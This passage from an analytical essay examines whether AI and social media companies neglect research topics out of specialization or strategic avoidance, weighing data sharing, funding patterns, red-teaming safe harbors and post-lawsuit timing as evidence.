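Total output also falls if the company keeps its logs to itself. When it shared them, the company and the university each spent 20 researcher-months and together produced ten evaluations and four audits. If the company does the four audits itself, they take 16 of its 20 months and leave time for two evaluations. The university adds two more, for a total of four instead of ten. The missing six would take the company 12 months, so it could spend almost that long preparing the logs for outsiders and the two would still get more done by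 sharing. But the company would have to do the work of preparing the data, and most of the benefit would go to other people. It may therefore decide not to share for ordinary selfish reasons, even if it doesn't fear the results.

Applying the test to a real topic takes three steps:

1. Does research on the topic need data from inside the company?
2. If so, is the company the only one that has the data?
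3. If so, does the company release the data on terms that allow results it would not welcome?

If a company refuses to share data that outsiders need and can't get elsewhere, it can't plausibly say that it has left the topic to them. If outsiders don't need the data or have another source, the company isn't holding them back, and this test gives no reason to doubt that it is specializing.

### Which topics need internal data?

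Outsiders can study some risks without much help from the company. To find out whether a model copies its training text, a researcher can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its numerical parameters), give it the opening of a book, and compare its continuation with the original. To look for bias, a researcher can ask a chatbot, through its public interface, to rate hundreds of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Neither experiment requires access to users' conversations, though some companies restrict outside testing.

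Even on these topics, outsiders can answer only some of the questions. Findings from an open-weight model may not hold for a closed one. Strauss and colleagues point out that a chatbot app may have safeguards that are missing when another business connects its own software to the same model. They found little or no published research on how widely those businesses add their own. A researcher can show that a model rates identical applicants differently, but needs records from employers or the AI company to learn how many real applicants were affected.

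Long-term dependence is much harder to study from outside. A researcher has to know whether the same person comes back more often over several months, and what they come back for. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying people's interactions with AI over time, describes two approaches outside the laboratory: asking people to keep diaries of their use, and analyzing records of their conversations over long periods. Diaries depend on people noticing a change in themselves and admitting it. Conversation records avoid that problem but can't show whether someone has stopped seeing their friends, so a good study would probably use both.

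| Question | What a researcher needs | Can outsiders get it without the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model copy its training text? | The model and the original text | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Does a model treat people differently because of their names? | A public interface | Yes, if the company permits testing |
| What do people use chatbots for? | A representative sample of conversations | Only from volunteers, who may not be typical |
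| How do businesses use AI models? | Records of business use | Partly, from the businesses |
| Do people become dependent on chatbots? | The same people's conversations over months or years | Only from volunteers, and in small numbers |

### Can volunteers replace the company's records?

*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* argues that social media companies are unusual because they have exclusive control of their data, while academics studying other industries can often generate their own. For example, a nutritionist can buy a soft drink and analyze it. Chatbots fall somewhere in between, since researchers can't see the company's records but users can share their own conversations.

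Outside researchers have had modest results so far in collecting their own data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable people, drew on 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. Only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short conversations and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. The donors chose what to share, and the transcripts didn't show how the characters were configured. The study also used an experiment in which 110 people talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. The experiment made it possible to follow the same people over time, but scheduled weekly conversations are not much like habitual use.

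One larger collection is WildChat, a public dataset that began with more than a million conversations from people who used OpenAI's models through the project's own chatbots and agreed twice to publication. People probably confide less when they know that strangers may read their conversations. Still, *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset available, and notes that recent usage reports by two AI companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content.

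Another project, the AI Observatory, combines seven datasets that researchers collected with users' consent. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that it contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models. It helps outsiders check the companies' claims, for which "there is no independent source", the project's co-leader Anka Reuel told Guo. But it has only about five conversations per user, too few to show anyone becoming dependent. The companies hold the only large body of evidence on dependence, so the terms on which they release it matter.

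### What have the companies released?

OpenAI publishes a lot of data about ChatGPT, but outsiders can't choose what it measures. In the study announced in *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's own economists and David Deming of Harvard used software to classify 1.5 million conversations without reading them. The company now also publishes regularly updated tables called Signals. By October 2026, *Signals individual data* (2026) covered messages from July 2024 to September 2026. In *Download data and methodology*, OpenAI invites researchers to use the tables under a license that lets anyone share and adapt them, so nobody needs permission to publish an unwelcome pattern.

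The tables were not much use for studying dependence when they first came out. The guide OpenAI issued with them shows that the category "self-expression" combined greetings and small talk, relationships and personal reflection, and games and role-play, so a researcher couldn't separate a lonely person's confession from someone typing "good morning". The tables also count messages, not people. If messages about relationships doubled, a researcher studying dependence would need to know whether twice as many people were writing them or the same people were writing twice as often, and the tables couldn't show that.

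The first version also left out deleted conversations, banned accounts, users who had opted out of training, and users who gave their age as under 18. Leaving out minors is easy to defend on privacy grounds, but the lawsuits against Character.AI concern teenagers.

OpenAI need not have designed the tables to hide dependence. Its economists built them largely to study work, which they divided finely using a standard American list of work activities. This fits drift at least as well as avoidance. Still, the published tables don't give outsiders the data they would need to study dependence, although OpenAI did study emotional use of ChatGPT with MIT.

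Anthropic has gone further by letting outsiders ask their own questions. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers choose what to ask about each conversation, such as what kind of advice the user wanted, and Claude reads the whole sample and records its answers. Software then groups similar answers, and the researchers see a description of each group and its size, but never the conversations.

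The Oxford group asked how people feel while using Claude, a question fairly close to dependence. Its early results suggest that people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved handing Claude consequential tasks, contrary to earlier research suggesting that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Anthropic says that understanding AI's effects on society is too big a job for AI companies alone. Unlike most companies that appeal to specialization, it gave outsiders some of the means to help.

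The contracts let the groups publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to withhold anything that would help people misuse Claude, and to check accuracy. It removed or edited less than 5% of the results it reviewed, mostly descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also withdrew the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading.

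Anthropic still kept a good deal of control. It chose groups it already knew and had the final say on which data to share, according to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Its staff assessed proposals for legal risk but say they did not consider whether the findings would flatter the company. The pilot excluded business customers, a gap that Strauss and colleagues had criticized in an earlier version of the tool.

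More importantly for research on dependence, each study took a single random sample from a short period and couldn't follow anyone over time. Anthropic's own analysis of programmers' use of Claude covered sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and its study of conversations that might distort people's beliefs compared user feedback across a whole year. The pilot is good evidence that Anthropic has no general policy of keeping outsiders away from the data, but much weaker evidence that it has left the study of long-term dependence to people able to do it.

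### Independence by permission

The written terms of a study may not show how independent it is in practice. For example, in 2020 Meta worked with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the American presidential election. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews, then published his conclusions in *Science* in 2023 as "Independence by Permission".

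Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and how the papers presented them. When they disagreed with Meta's researchers about methods, the academics made the final decision. Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from it. Meta claims in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence.

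But Meta could refuse a proposal on privacy or legal grounds, and it limited which experiments were possible. The academics could test what happened when people left Facebook or saw posts in chronological order, but they couldn't invent a new feature and see whether it reduced polarization. They also had to work through Meta's staff because they didn't have access to the raw data. Temporary jobs at Meta would have given them access, but they had turned those down to protect their independence.

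This left the academics dependent on what Meta's staff chose to mention. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics regretted not having such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. A different team was already using another kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of candor. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.

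Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook had not done much to polarize Americans. The order could just as easily have an innocent explanation, since the experiments were the quickest to analyze and the most likely to get into a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it.

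Wagner considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think others should copy the arrangement. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes his conclusion that "independence by permission is not independent at all." That seems slightly too strong, because control over interpretation is valuable and many company-funded researchers don't have it. But his account shows that a company can allow unwelcome answers while limiting the questions researchers can ask, so the third step of the data test has to cover both.

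Outsiders who can't see the raw data may also be unable to catch the company's mistakes. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* describes Social Science One, an earlier partnership between Meta and academics. Meta accidentally left out nearly half of its American users, those without a detectable political affiliation, from a dataset it gave to at least 110 researchers. The researchers had to re-examine their work when the corrected data arrived.

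Anthropic's pilot had no observer like Wagner, so most public information about how it worked comes from Anthropic. The pilot would also fail his requirement that researchers have the raw data. But that requirement is harder to justify for private chatbot conversations than for posts written for others to read, and Anthropic says its own employees don't read the conversations when they use the tool for research.

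A company's choice of partners can also matter. Wagner noted that the academics in the Meta project already had links with Social Science One, so a critic could call them pre-vetted. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, found that almost every author with six or more social media papers in the leading journals had recent ties to the industry, most often through collaboration. If access helps researchers publish and publishing helps them get access, a few who are on good terms with the companies may come to dominate a field even if no one suppresses a result.

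### Is privacy a reason or a pretext?

Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping conversation records private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023) reports growing concern about data breaches and re-identification, or working out who is behind supposedly anonymous records. Some records would show people how to get around a model's safeguards. Sharing also takes money and staff time, and Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive to run even with three groups it knew well.

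Legal exposure is a more ambiguous reason for withholding data. A company might fear that users will sue it for revealing their conversations, and a company that wanted outsiders to do the research would have the same fear. Or it might fear that the records will show its product harming people. Withholding them for that reason is strategic avoidance by definition, even if lawyers sensibly advise it. The safe harbors that Strauss and colleagues propose would not address the second fear if they protected companies only against privacy claims.

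Privacy is a poor reason for a large AI company to refuse all outside questions about its records. Before releasing the results of its pilot, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The team couldn't identify anyone, although it did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. A company whose real obstacle is privacy could build a similar tool, or at least explain why one would not work.

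Privacy is a real problem for research on dependence, though. OpenAI protects its tables with *differential privacy*, which means adding random noise so that including or leaving out any one message can change the probability of a published result by a factor of at most about seven, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee covers single messages, but someone who confides in ChatGPT every night sends thousands. Protecting all of them together would take far more noise, perhaps enough to hide the pattern a researcher is looking for. Anthropic argues that nobody could easily identify users by combining its studies, because each draws on a different sample, but says it would have to reconsider if it allowed research that followed people over time.

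A company could avoid much of the privacy problem by asking adult users whether researchers may follow their conversations for a year. It could then publish how the volunteers' use differed from everyone else's. Anthropic already shares de-identified interview responses with outside researchers when participants have agreed to it. Volunteers would still be unrepresentative, and their conversations might mention people who had not consented. But a company that cites users' privacy as a reason to withhold data, and has never asked users for permission, has not tried to solve the problem.

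It also helps if the company says in advance what it counts as a breach of privacy. Under Anthropic's written rules, an unflattering finding about users in general is not a breach, for example that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners. Without such a rule, a company can apply its privacy standards more strictly to awkward subjects. Wagner thought that Meta was more willing to share totals, such as how many people liked misinformation, than to let researchers analyze what people had written, and that it was nervous about both privacy and public relations. The text of a post reveals more about its author than a total, so Meta may have been protecting users or avoiding awkward findings.

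Evidence of a pretext is stronger when the stated reason doesn't cover what the company did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe allegations by four Meta employees that the company deleted evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. That could justify removing a child's name or words, but not a count of children who had reported harm, so whether the explanation holds depends on what Meta deleted. Insiders can also state the motive directly. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* cites a New York Times report in which a former overseer of CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking posts, said the company did not want to "make the data available for others to do the hard work".

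Most outsiders will never have an insider's account, but they can make the company a specific request. In the earlier example, a refusal to share chat logs had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, because six in ten specializing companies would also refuse. Suppose a university offers to pay for a study using volunteers, with an outside privacy audit and no access to anyone else's conversations. Perhaps only two in ten specializing companies would refuse, compared with nine in ten avoiding ones. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raise the probability of avoidance from 50% to 82%. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they give critics a reason to make such offers and publish the replies.

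## Does the company pay for outside work or stand in its way?

If a company leaves a topic to outsiders because they can study it more cheaply, we would expect it to welcome their work and often help pay for it. If it fears the findings, we would expect it to obstruct them. The funding test compares these predictions with how the company treats outside researchers.

Companies have several ways to support or hinder research, and each can have an explanation other than the obvious one.

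| What the company does | Why it may mean less than it seems |
|---|---|
| Gives grants | The company can choose subjects that are unlikely to embarrass it |
| Offers free or deeper access to its models | It can favor friendly researchers, or withdraw the access later |
| Pays for fellowships and internships | It may mainly want to recruit the students |
| Runs joint studies | It may control the data and the design |
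| Forbids testing in its terms of use | It may have written the terms to stop criminals |
| Suspends researchers' accounts | It may be unable to tell a researcher from an attacker |
| Demands approval rights over papers | It may need to protect users' privacy |
| Makes legal threats | It may be protecting users' data, or fighting an unrelated lawsuit |

The same company often does both. OpenAI contributed to the UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund in February 2026. That September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. OpenAI's refusal can't have lasted long, because the institute published tests of two OpenAI models on December 1. Still, looking only at the grant would have given too favorable a picture.

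Meta's record is just as mixed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships. But when the NYU Ad Observatory collected data for research on Facebook, the company threatened legal action on the grounds that it had not authorized the collection.

### Do the rules let outsiders test the models?

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. The companies generally prohibited users from getting around a model's safeguards or making it produce hate speech or misinformation. But researchers have to try those things to find out whether the safeguards work. A company could then close their accounts without giving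 a reason, or sue them.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. The exception is Midjourney, an image generator company, which repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests had found a "visual plagiarism problem". It also added a warning to its terms that it would pursue users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Midjourney has a legitimate interest in stopping infringement, but the artist's findings mainly threatened Midjourney itself, so this case looks more like avoidance than most.

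Other restrictions are easier to justify. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported a block that most people would probably want. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes security researchers who switched from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to open-source ones, some of them Chinese, because safeguards against hackers also obstructed their work. The companies gain nothing by driving these researchers to competitors, so the safeguards are probably too broad. A restriction is stronger evidence of avoidance when it blocks research that could embarrass the company than when it blocks dangerous research.

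Fear of suspension can also change what outsiders study. Longpre and colleagues report that some may choose mild attacks on text models over more provocative tests involving images or models that can use other software. Their evidence is informal and comes from people who went ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. If the effect is large, it weakens the interest test, because the companies would have helped lower the university baseline that critics use to judge them.

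Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to penalize researchers' accounts for the same work. The company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. It would also promise not to restrict a study just because the results might hurt its business, a commitment that a company avoiding a topic would have reason to resist.

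Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't rely on the protection just by posing as researchers, because it would depend on what people did, and anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This works well for research on bias or plagiarism but less well for research on weapons, where advance approval makes more sense because taking away someone's protection afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

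In March 2024, the companies' safe harbors mostly covered conventional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Of the four largest companies, only Google gave users any justification when it enforced its rules, but it was also the only one without an access program for researchers. Only OpenAI had an appeals process. It also extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although it left the scope unclear. This concession required little of OpenAI, but it is the kind of response we would expect from a company that specializes rather than avoids.

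Progress since then has been partial. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the safe harbor covers people who study safety and unexpected behavior as well as conventional security. But adoption is voluntary, so it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

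In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying members of the public who report safety problems and opportunities for abuse, even when they aren't security flaws. That gives outsiders a reason to look for problems with its products. But a bounty suits problems that one person can demonstrate in a report. It is much less useful for someone studying whether a chatbot has changed how a profession works, since that research may take years and reveal no specific flaw.

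### OpenAI's subpoenas

Legal pressure can discourage critics even if the company never sues them. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had criticized OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company and helped draft SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin's complaint that the company wanted all his private communications about SB 53.

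NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, that Encode had taken Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that using a sheriff was standard procedure. But according to The Decoder, Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53, and had never spoken to Encode's staff.

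Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Encode's funders and its contact with Musk. It fits the request for messages about SB 53 less well, unless OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind the bill. Either way, these groups are mainly advocates, so the subpoenas are better evidence of how OpenAI treats political opponents than of how it treats research on a neglected topic.

A case closer to research came from OpenAI's copyright dispute with The New York Times. The newspaper had tested OpenAI's model to support its claims. Longpre and colleagues note that when OpenAI sought to have the lawsuit dismissed, it argued that this testing amounted to hacking. Defendants often attack the other side's evidence, so this doesn't prove a general policy. But an academic planning a similar test would have had reason to worry.

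### Why money alone proves little

A company that gives generously to universities and never threatens anyone could still be avoiding a topic. Grants cost little compared with regulation, improve the company's image, and give it influence over people who want another grant. Kirkham (2022) argues in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* that the possibility of losing a company's support can discourage academics from criticizing it, even if the company never mentions that possibility.

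A lack of grants also proves little. Brundage argued when he left OpenAI that outsiders are more credible because they are independent. If so, taking the company's money might destroy the advantage that suited them to the work. Kirkham suggests that companies fund organizations instead of named individuals, and let reviewers with no ties to the company choose the projects without knowing who proposed them. OpenAI's donation to the British fund is closer to this than a grant to a professor it chose would be.

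But even grants that leave researchers completely free can bias a field. Holman and Bruner (2017) show in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* how this could happen without a company corrupting anyone. In what they call *industrial selection*, the company finds honest researchers whose methods already favor its product and helps them do more of the same work.

Their main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to tell whether the drugs worked. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, who published a great deal and became influential. Their method gradually became standard. When Winkle found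 signs of deadly side effects and began studying the drugs more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts.

In 1989, a large randomized trial showed that the drugs increased the risk of death. By then they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, so they had not bought his opinion.

### A model of honest researchers and a biased field

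Holman and Bruner built a computer model to check whether selection alone could have this effect. The simulated researchers want only the truth, and funding never changes their beliefs directly. The model works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. In reality patients do better without the drug, with a success rate of 50% compared with 45%.
2. The researchers measure success in different ways, so each has a personal success rate for each option, drawn at random around the true one. One researcher's method might give the drug 49%, another's 42%.
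3. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they currently think is better. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement learns a method from someone already in the field, and is more likely to learn it from a researcher who runs more trials.
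5. The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, this means any method that puts the rate above 48%.

Researchers with company funding produce more of the data that everyone else learns from, and they train more of the next generation. Suppose five of the 20 researchers use methods that favor the drug, everyone runs 75 trials, and one of the other 15 retires. The newcomer who replaces them has a 26% chance of learning a favorable method. If the company pays for each of the five to run another 100 trials, the chance rises to 45%.

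In the simulations, even modest funding made the researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered their chances further. Groups whose methods varied more at the start were less reliable. When all the researchers used the same unbiased method, the company had nobody to select and its money did no harm.

Public funding can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who runs 60 doesn't qualify, but she does if the company pays for another 20. An equally productive colleague whose method is less convenient for the company gets nothing from either. The agency did much more good when it ignored the trials that the company had paid for.

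Kirkham complains that some public funders often favor applicants who already have a company as a partner, and notes that Microsoft was listed as a partner on more than £340 million of grants from Britain's engineering research council.

The model shows that industrial selection is possible, but not that it is common. In the model, researchers never debate which method is best, and nobody runs a decisive trial. In the real case, such a trial was run, and several of its leaders had taken industry money. The model is therefore most worrying where a decisive study would be slow, expensive or impossible without the company.

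Social media research may be a field where a company can influence results through its choice of whom to fund. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that many experiments ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks, although the suspected harms, such as depression and extremism, may build up over years and not disappear in a short break. Researchers can sincerely prefer such experiments, since random assignment is a good way to find causes. But a company that funded only those researchers would tend to get reassuring results, and it could truthfully say that it had never interfered.

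### When true findings distract

A company can also fund accurate research on a different cause of the harm. O’Connor and Freeborn (2025) call this "industrial distraction" in their paper of the same name. Coca-Cola, for example, funded a research group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. Exercise is good for people and the studies may have been sound, but they drew attention away from sugary drinks. Tobacco companies similarly promoted research on asbestos and air pollution, which are real causes of lung disease.

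O'Connor and Freeborn use probabilities to show why this can work even on a perfectly rational person. Suppose she is 60% sure that sugary drinks contribute to obesity and 40% sure that inactivity does. She then learns that obesity has risen, which raises her figures to 77% and 52%. Next she reads a convincing study showing that inactivity does contribute. Since inactivity explains part of the rise, there is less left for sugar to explain, and her confidence that sugar contributes drops to 63%. The study doesn't examine sugar, but it reverses most of the increase in her confidence that followed the news about obesity.

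63% is the right answer given what she has read, so one could object that she has simply become better informed. But if someone had paid for equally good research on sugar, she would have read that too. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the company chooses which true things people hear about, and picks causes that will take attention away from its product.

They describe two variations. Companies can promote a supposed remedy, as the sugar industry did with research on a vaccine against tooth decay, or they can emphasize the side effects of a policy they dislike. For instance, groups with ties to oil and gas have publicized the danger that wind turbines pose to birds and whales. The side effects can be real, but the remedies usually depend on exaggeration, since a remedy that worked would make the product less harmful.

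Technology companies can do the same. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. This research is useful, but it treats misinformation as a problem of user behavior and leaves aside what the companies choose to show users. An AI company could pay for excellent studies of how schools fail to prepare people for a changing job market, but fund none on which jobs its own product eliminates.

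It is easier to tell distraction from specialization by the pattern across many grants than by any single grant. A grant to a university to study schools, for example, could be either, because schools should be studied and universities may be the best place to do it.

### Industry ties in social media research

The most detailed evidence of such a pattern comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether any of the 1,210 authors had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period for which the journal requires authors to disclose competing interests (three to five years).

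Bak-Coleman and colleagues found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned them, even counting the authors' affiliations and acknowledgments. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the authors should have disclosed. The real figures are probably higher, because the search relied on public records. When the researchers compared those records with the CVs of journal editors, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

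The support was also concentrated. Only 21% of the authors had any ties to the companies, and a tenth of all authors accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Academic editors with such ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. This resembles the heart-drug case, in which the companies' favored researchers went on to write textbooks and advise regulators.

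For the funding test, the most relevant result is how the ties varied by subject. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups according to the works they cited:

| Subject | Ties to industry |
|---|---|
| Misinformation sharing | More common than average |
| Mental health | About average |
| Political behavior | About average |
| Social network analysis | About average |
| Platform dynamics | Less common than average |

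The papers on misinformation sharing were often experiments on why people pass on false headlines. Those on platform dynamics dealt more with how networks are structured and change. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such work is more likely to reveal harms caused by the platforms themselves. This is roughly what industrial distraction predicts. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing, and as a group they got much more public attention, although each received about half as many academic citations.

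The result for mental health fits less neatly with the idea that Meta steered money away from damaging topics. Few subjects have caused the company more trouble, so it should have had fewer ties there, unless it was funding the reassuring side of the debate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for bias in the choice of subjects, not in the findings within each one, so their study can't show whether it was.

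They also say they don't know what caused the pattern. The companies may have changed what researchers chose to study, or supported people already interested in misinformation. It is also unclear whether company ties help researchers become prominent or companies seek out researchers who already are. A more innocent explanation is that people who model networks mathematically may need less help from companies.

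The study's definition of a tie is also broad. A grant from Microsoft counts even if the paper is about Facebook, and so does having co-written a paper with a company employee. A broad definition makes sense for disclosure, since a finding about one platform can affect them all, but it makes the ties a poor measure of what any one company wanted. Even the critics have ties, as two of the four authors declare that Google or Meta covered their accommodation at conferences.

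### Comparing the grants with the gaps

A sharper version of the funding test would compare the topics a company pays outsiders to study with the topics it neglects in its own research. This would require sorting both its papers and its grants by subject, using the same categories and a baseline chosen beforehand. The three explanations then predict different patterns of spending:

| Kind of topic | Specialization | Strategic avoidance | Drift |
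|---|---|---|---|
| The company already studies it | Few grants | Some grants | Most grants |
| The company neglects it, and the findings would be harmless | Many grants | Many grants | Few grants |
| The company neglects it, and the findings could be damaging | Many grants | Few or no grants | Few grants |

Avoidance and drift both leave damaging topics unfunded. But a company practicing avoidance has no reason to neglect harmless topics, whereas under drift a company funds research close to its existing interests. So a critic has to show both that the company failed to fund research on a sensitive subject and that it funded research on other subjects just as far from its own work.

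The study of social media papers shows where the companies had ties, but it doesn't separate grants from collaboration or compare those ties with the companies' own research. OpenAI's donation to the alignment fund belongs mostly in the middle row, and we would expect grants of that kind under either specialization or avoidance. Its grants for research on mental health are a better test, because some of the findings could damage the company.

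How strongly a grant counts against avoidance depends on its subject, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a company is equally likely to be specializing or avoiding, and that eight in ten specializing companies and seven in ten avoiding ones would fund some kind of outside safety research. Learning that the company has done so would lower the probability of avoidance only from 50% to 47%. Now suppose that five in ten specializing companies, but only one in ten avoiding ones, would fund independent work on a damaging topic that they neglect. Such a grant would lower the probability from 50% to 17%. Its absence would raise the probability only to 64%, since half of the specializing companies wouldn't have made one either.

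The comparison should include the company's calls for proposals as well as the grants it awards. A company can't fund a study that nobody proposes, but it decides which subjects are eligible. It can also accept a topic and exclude the most important question. In a project with the Center for Open Science, Meta is giving four outside laboratories data about teenagers' use of its platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the researchers are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. The restriction could be there to protect privacy, but it prevents the project from showing whether particular kinds of posts do harm. Anyone sorting grants by title would still count the project as support for research on teenagers' well-being.

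Critics should also follow what happens to researchers after they publish something unwelcome. Winkle had industry funding until he began finding that the drugs were dangerous, so his early grants would have made the companies look open-minded. A grant renewed after a bad result is much better evidence than a first grant that a company wants to know the answer.

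## Do the gaps change when commercial pressure changes?

The skills and equipment that make one group better suited than another to study a topic usually change slowly. A lawsuit against a chatbot company, for example, doesn't make a psychology department better at studying loneliness. The timing test relies on this. If a company drops a topic soon after a lawsuit, a product launch, a lobbying campaign or a leak like Meta's in 2021, avoidance explains the timing better than specialization does.

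Comparative advantage can occasionally shift suddenly, such as when a company opens its records to universities. Product launches make the test especially hard to interpret because they make bad findings more damaging and also let anyone with an account study the product. A company that stops auditing its chatbot for bias in the year the chatbot goes on sale may be afraid of the results, or it may have noticed that universities can now do the audits without its help. A lawsuit is a cleaner test because it makes bad findings more damaging without giving outsiders much new access.

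How quickly papers stop appearing also matters. Research often takes a year or more, so if papers stop within weeks of a lawsuit, somebody has probably held back work that was nearly ready. If the company merely stops approving new projects, the gap opens a year or two later, and by then drift could also have caused it.

### Measuring the change

Comparing a company's papers before and after an event isn't enough, because interest in the topic may have fallen everywhere. It is better to compare the company's change with the universities' change over the same period, as in this invented example:

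| Share of papers on a sensitive topic | Before the lawsuit | After the lawsuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Universities | 20% | 18% | −2 points |

The company's share fell 8 points more than the universities' did, and that difference needs explaining. Economists call this calculation *difference in differences*. It assumes that the company would have followed the universities' trend without the lawsuit, which is more plausible if the two shares had moved together for several years before it.

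Subtraction can give impossible answers when the starting points differ. If the company had started at 5% and the universities had fallen from 20% to 10%, subtraction would predict a company share of −5%. Comparing proportions would predict 2.5%, half the company's starting share.

Avoidance is only one possible explanation for the 8 points:

- The company may have published more on other subjects. If it wrote 20 papers on the topic out of 100 before the lawsuit and 20 out of 200 afterwards, its share halved although it dropped nothing.
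- One or two productive researchers may have left for unrelated reasons.
- The company may have moved staff to its products and cut back on every topic that doesn't help to sell them.
- Researchers may be doing the same work under a new name that a keyword search misses.
- The company may have published unusually many papers just before the lawsuit, so that its output would have fallen anyway.

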